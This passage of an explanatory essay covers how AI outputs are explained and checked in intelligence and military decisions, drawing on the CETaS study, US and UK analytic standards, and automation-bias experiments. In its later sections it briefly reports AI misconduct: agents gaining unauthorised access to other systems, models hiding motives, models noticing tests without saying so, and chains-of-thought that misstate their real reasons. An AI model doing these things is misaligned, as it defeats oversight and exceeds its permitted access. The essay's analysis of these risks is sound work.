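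The person who decides is also further from the model. In the UK, intelligence agencies collect information, all-source analysts combine it into an assessment, and ministers and senior officials act on the assessment. Any explanation of the model's output has to pass through several people before it reaches those ministers and officials.

### What British officials wanted to know

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the government, commissioned a study of this problem from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) asked how analysts should present conclusions that rest partly or wholly on machine learning. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they reviewed earlier research, spoke to 30 analysts and other officials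 in interviews and focus groups, and ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials. The exercise concerned election security and used outputs from a fictional but technically plausible AI classification system.

The senior officials scrutinised these outputs much more than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model they couldn't interpret, and they wanted evidence from other sources to support its outputs. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. An AI output could therefore prompt an investigation, but it wasn't enough on its own for high-stakes action. A minority asked about the system's past use, training and evaluation. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, and a participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

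Most of these requests concern the system's history or independent evidence, and neither a heatmap nor a chain-of-thought supplies those.

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations, which come down to the following:

- Write guidance with standard terms for AI-related uncertainty, and say when an assessment should mention that analysts used AI.
- Keep the assessment readable for everyone, and offer technical detail on request.
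- Train analysts, and brief decision-makers on the basics of AI.
- Offer a short expert briefing just before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI.
- Set up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, and have each organisation check whether a system suits a particular problem.

They also propose simplifying technical information in stages. Analysts would reduce a model's error rates and other metrics to two measures, accuracy and historic consistency, and then to a single confidence rating. That rating would help them choose the words for the final assessment.

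Analysts could misjudge likelihood if they treat a system's accuracy as the probability that its answer is correct. Suppose a system looks for social media accounts run by a foreign government. It classifies 95% of foreign-run accounts and 95% of ordinary accounts correctly, and 1 account in 100 is foreign-run. Among 10,000 accounts, it flags 95 of the 100 foreign-run ones and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so a flagged account has a 16% chance (95 in 590) of being foreign-run. On the scale that American analysts use, 16% is "very unlikely", even though "95% accurate" sounds almost certain. An analyst can rate the likelihood reliably only by also considering how common foreign-run accounts are.

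The study is limited because the exercise was a single session, the officials knew that researchers were observing them, and the fictional system was a classifier rather than a language model that could write out its reasoning.

### From the tabletop to the battlefield

A few months before the study appeared, the same research centre published *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023). The report judged generative AI too unreliable for the highest-stakes security work, and not ready for uses where accountability requires explainability.

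Military use has since grown quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data to help American forces identify targets. Using Maven, 20 people in an army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

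Hughes and colleagues expected decision-makers to ask for less assurance as they became used to AI. That prediction is probably right, but familiarity with a system is not evidence that it works.

### What human analysts have to show

Intelligence agencies already have rules for explaining a judgement, partly because of past failures. The 2004 Butler Review found that several key British judgements before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the UK created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) in 2005, and its holder now leads a profession of over 1,700 analysts.

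The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets their rules for expressing uncertainty in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive gives each term for likelihood a range, so "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. It treats confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence and logic. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so an analyst might write that an attack is likely and then, in another sentence, that confidence is low because the judgement depends on one intercepted message.

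British analysts make the same distinction. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (March 2025) describes a Probability Yardstick for likelihood and separate Analytical Confidence Ratings for the strengths and limitations of a judgement. The ratings can also indicate how susceptible a judgement is to change.

The table compares some of the American requirements with the two displays.

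| Requirement | Attention heatmap | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and credibility of sources | Can suggest passages to check, but not whether they are credible | Can discuss sources, but may omit one that changed the answer |
| Likelihood | None | Can use the right term, but only past results show whether it is accurate |
| Confidence and the reasons for it | None | Can give reasons, which may not be the real ones |
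| Evidence kept apart from assumptions | None | Can separate them, but may present an assumption as a fact |
| Alternative explanations | None | Can list them, whether or not they affected the answer |
| Signs that would change the judgement | None | Can name them, and a rerun can test them |

A heatmap satisfies almost none of the rows. A chain-of-thought can satisfy all of them in form, which is a problem because a language model can easily imitate the style of a careful assessment. For example, it could describe a source as reliable when the original report expressed doubts. The American directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires analysts to take descriptions of intelligence sources from the source documents and explain any substantial change. Software could copy those descriptions directly so that the model can't rewrite them.

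The likelihood terms are harder to check. If the model calls 100 events "likely", between 55 and 80 of them should happen. An agency can test this on frequent events such as ship movements, but it has far fewer invasions to test it on.

Human analysts don't always meet these standards either. The National Intelligence University reports that agencies have struggled to apply Directive 203 because it did not define confidence levels, so analysts have used them inconsistently.

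The standards also don't require a faithful record of the analyst's thinking. Analysts must be aware of their own assumptions, but colleagues review the evidence and the argument. One could therefore accept an AI-drafted assessment whose sources and logic hold up, regardless of how the model produced it. This argument is good when a reviewer can read all the evidence, but much weaker when the model has selected ten reports from 50,000, because the reviewer can't see what it passed over. PHIA expects assessments to include contradictory information that significantly affects a judgement, and a chain-of-thought that omits a contradictory report gives the reviewer no reason to look for one.

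### A nine-country experiment on taking advice

The officials in the CETaS exercise were wary of AI, but people can also rely on it too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this by giving a military task to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the UK.

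1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by visual features, and practised on five pictures with feedback.
2. They classified ten more aircraft, partly hidden from view, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.
3. After most answers, an adviser gave its own identification. The researchers varied at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether it was right.
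4. Participants kept their answer or switched.

Participants switched 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Describing the AI as extensively tested increased switching by only about 1.7 percentage points.

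But switching isn't necessarily a mistake, since the adviser was sometimes right. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and guessing would give 2.5. People who can't do a task have good reason to listen to an adviser. The curve therefore shows who follows AI advice, but not necessarily who follows it too much.

#### Cadets and civilians

The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring overreliance. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

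Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the other group. The analysis adjusts for this, but the groups also came from different countries and took part three years apart.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it wasn't. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the researchers decided at random whether advice was right, so the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were responding to a label. That is sensible if labels are honest, but it means that an empty claim about testing can mislead people just as a bad explanation can. (The paper also gives two overall switching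 rates for cadets, 6.5% and 14%, without explaining the difference.)

The study also reports "algorithm aversion", or rejecting correct advice, in about 45% of trials in both groups. This figure is probably much too high. The number of trials matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which apparently includes rounds where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and participants who kept their answer in those rounds were not rejecting the advice.

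Neither experiment gave participants any explanation of the advice, so they can't show whether a heatmap or a chain-of-thought would have helped.

### Trust without better decisions

In Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (2026), the human factors researcher Myke Cohen argues that transparent design can increase users' trust without improving their decisions. He considers this especially dangerous in defence, where opponents look for weaknesses and users may examine a trusted system less carefully.

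Cohen presents no data for this claim, but some of the experiments described earlier support it. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, while their accuracy barely changed. Other results fit the claim less well, such as the finding that people judged exam answers somewhat better with the full chain-of-thought. Cohen's objection is a strong argument against assuming that transparency always helps, but transparency may still help in some cases.

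Cohen also points out that users can interpret the same display differently. An airport security officer may find "90% confident" too low to let a bag through, while a clinician may find it implausibly high for a diagnosis. He therefore wants developers to test the person and the AI together, under realistic conditions, instead of testing the model alone.

It is difficult to say how much the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes should have trusted its systems when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Cohen lists this as a case of too much trust in a system. Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of too little, because in their account the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected the identification. The Patriot missile accidents of 2003 are a clearer case of too much trust. Horowitz and Kahn describe how errors in automated identification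 and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings contributed to three deaths.

A display that only raised trust in the system would have done harm in the Patriot units, though it would have helped on the Vincennes if Kahn and colleagues are right. Both crews needed a way to tell whether the system was right about the aircraft they were tracking.

### What the rules require

British and American defence policies require people to understand AI systems but do not specify how. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers include mechanisms to make this possible. It accepts that some machine learning is difficult to explain fully, but the ministry must still be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy those who are accountable.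 A 2024 directive, JSP 936, tells defence organisations how to apply the policy's principles.

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI call for personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and for auditable methods and data sources. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives them clear feedback on the system's status. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train personnel to understand what these systems can and can't do, partly to reduce automation bias.

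None of these texts clearly requires a faithful explanation of each output. A commander could probably comply by knowing under what conditions a system works, how often it fails and how to switch it off.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems that are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a police force uses the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act does apply. Since February 2025 it has banned some police uses, such as predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. It classes many other systems as high-risk, including those that evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess the risk that a traveller poses or help examine asylum applications.

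EU rules will require developers of high-risk AI systems to make outputs clear enough for users to interpret. The people who oversee these systems will need to be able to override them and stay alert to automation bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply to police and border systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. A border officer therefore can't yet use these rules to demand an interpretable output, and an intelligence analyst working on national security still won't be able to in 2027.

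### Should trust rest on testing instead?

Many people think understanding a model's internals matters less than knowing how well it performs. Police rely on sniffer dogs because of their training and record, even though the dogs can't explain their alerts. Knowing how a system works also doesn't settle whether a particular use is appropriate. Commanders can misuse a well-understood system by using it on a type of terrain where nobody has tested it.

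*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper from the defence think tank RUSI and the defence company QinetiQ, argues that trust in military AI depends on training, command structures and culture as well as on solving problems of interpretability and data quality.

Testing has limits too. If a system has made no errors in a series of independent test cases, a common rule of thumb gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

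**highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases without an error**

If a model makes no errors in 300 cases, its true error rate is probably below 1%, but after only 30 such cases the rate could still be 10%. An agency can collect thousands of test images of tanks, but it may have only a few dozen past crises that resemble a brigade at the border. Participants raised the same worry with Hughes and colleagues, asking how a model could build credibility if it was suitable for only one very specific context.

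The rule also assumes that future cases will resemble the tests, but in war the opponent deliberately changes conditions. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine learning models got worse over time as conditions changed.

How much interpretability can add depends on when people use it.

#### Before deployment

Suppose nearly every attack in an agency's archive happened in summer, and a model trained on it has learned to classify summer troop movements as attacks. The model does well in testing because the test cases come from the same archive. A researcher can find the flaw by changing only the dates, but has to suspect it first. Tools that read the model's activations could help by showing that it represents the season while classifying troop movements.

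Such tools are far from reliable, and in Anthropic's own tests they usually failed to reveal a model's hidden motive. But testers have weeks and can check each suggestion by experiment, so they lose only an afternoon to a false lead.

Another, newer reason not to rely on tests alone is that models may recognize them. Descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that it sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. If a model can tell it is being tested, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Tests should still decide whether an agency buys a system, and interpretability is most valuable for finding which tests are missing.

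#### During a decision

A track record shows how often a system is right, but not whether it is right in a particular case. If it has been right about 95% of troop movements, a minister reading its assessment of one brigade wants to know whether that assessment is among the other 5%. A faithful explanation could in principle help, but a chain-of-thought may leave out factors that influenced the assessment, and text generated from activations is too often wrong in its details to support a single decision in either intelligence or cyber defence.

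Rerunning the model is more useful here too. If the verdict changes from "attack" to "exercise" when the analyst removes one intercepted message, the assessment depends on that message, and the analyst should find out who sent it and whether it could be a deception. The result also fits the existing standards in Directive 203, under which analysts should say how a judgement depends on its assumptions and what would change it.

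Time is the main obstacle to checking a system's proposed targets. If 20 analysts work separately and spend ten minutes on each target, checking 1,000 targets takes more than eight hours, and commanders would lose much of the speed they want from the system. They could check only the doubtful cases, but they would need a reliable way to identify them. The case for relying on testing is strongest for decisions made at this pace, provided that the targets resemble those in the tests.

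#### After a failure

An investigation has more time and concerns one known case, such as a strike that hit a school. A good record of earlier strikes doesn't do much to explain why that strike went wrong.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make systems more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. It begins with the incidents of summer 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of OpenAI itself.

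Their point applies especially to a mistaken strike. The commander may have ignored a warning, the vendor may have known about a flaw, or the model may have failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. Different people are responsible in each case, and investigators may not be able to tell which one occurred without knowing what the model did.

Investigators may not always have to look inside the model to determine who was at fault. They can often tell from what the operator saw, what the tests had covered and what the orders were. Kahn and colleagues note that if official procedures require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the error comes from the senior officers who wrote those procedures.

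Where the model's behaviour does matter, investigators need the exact version of the model, the complete input, the results of any searches and the full chain-of-thought rather than a summary. A model's activations depend on its parameters and the text it has processed, so investigators with these records can recompute them months later, with only small numerical differences. They can also remove one report and see whether the output changes. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) makes a similar argument about outside auditors, who may have to evaluate a model after its release when users can see only a "sanitized summary" of its reasoning.

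The law doesn't yet guarantee that these records will exist. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. In 2023, Janjeva and colleagues recommended that AI agents in national security record their actions and decisions. A defence ministry can write such requirements into its contracts without waiting for legislation, including a duty to keep old versions of a model after the vendor has replaced them.
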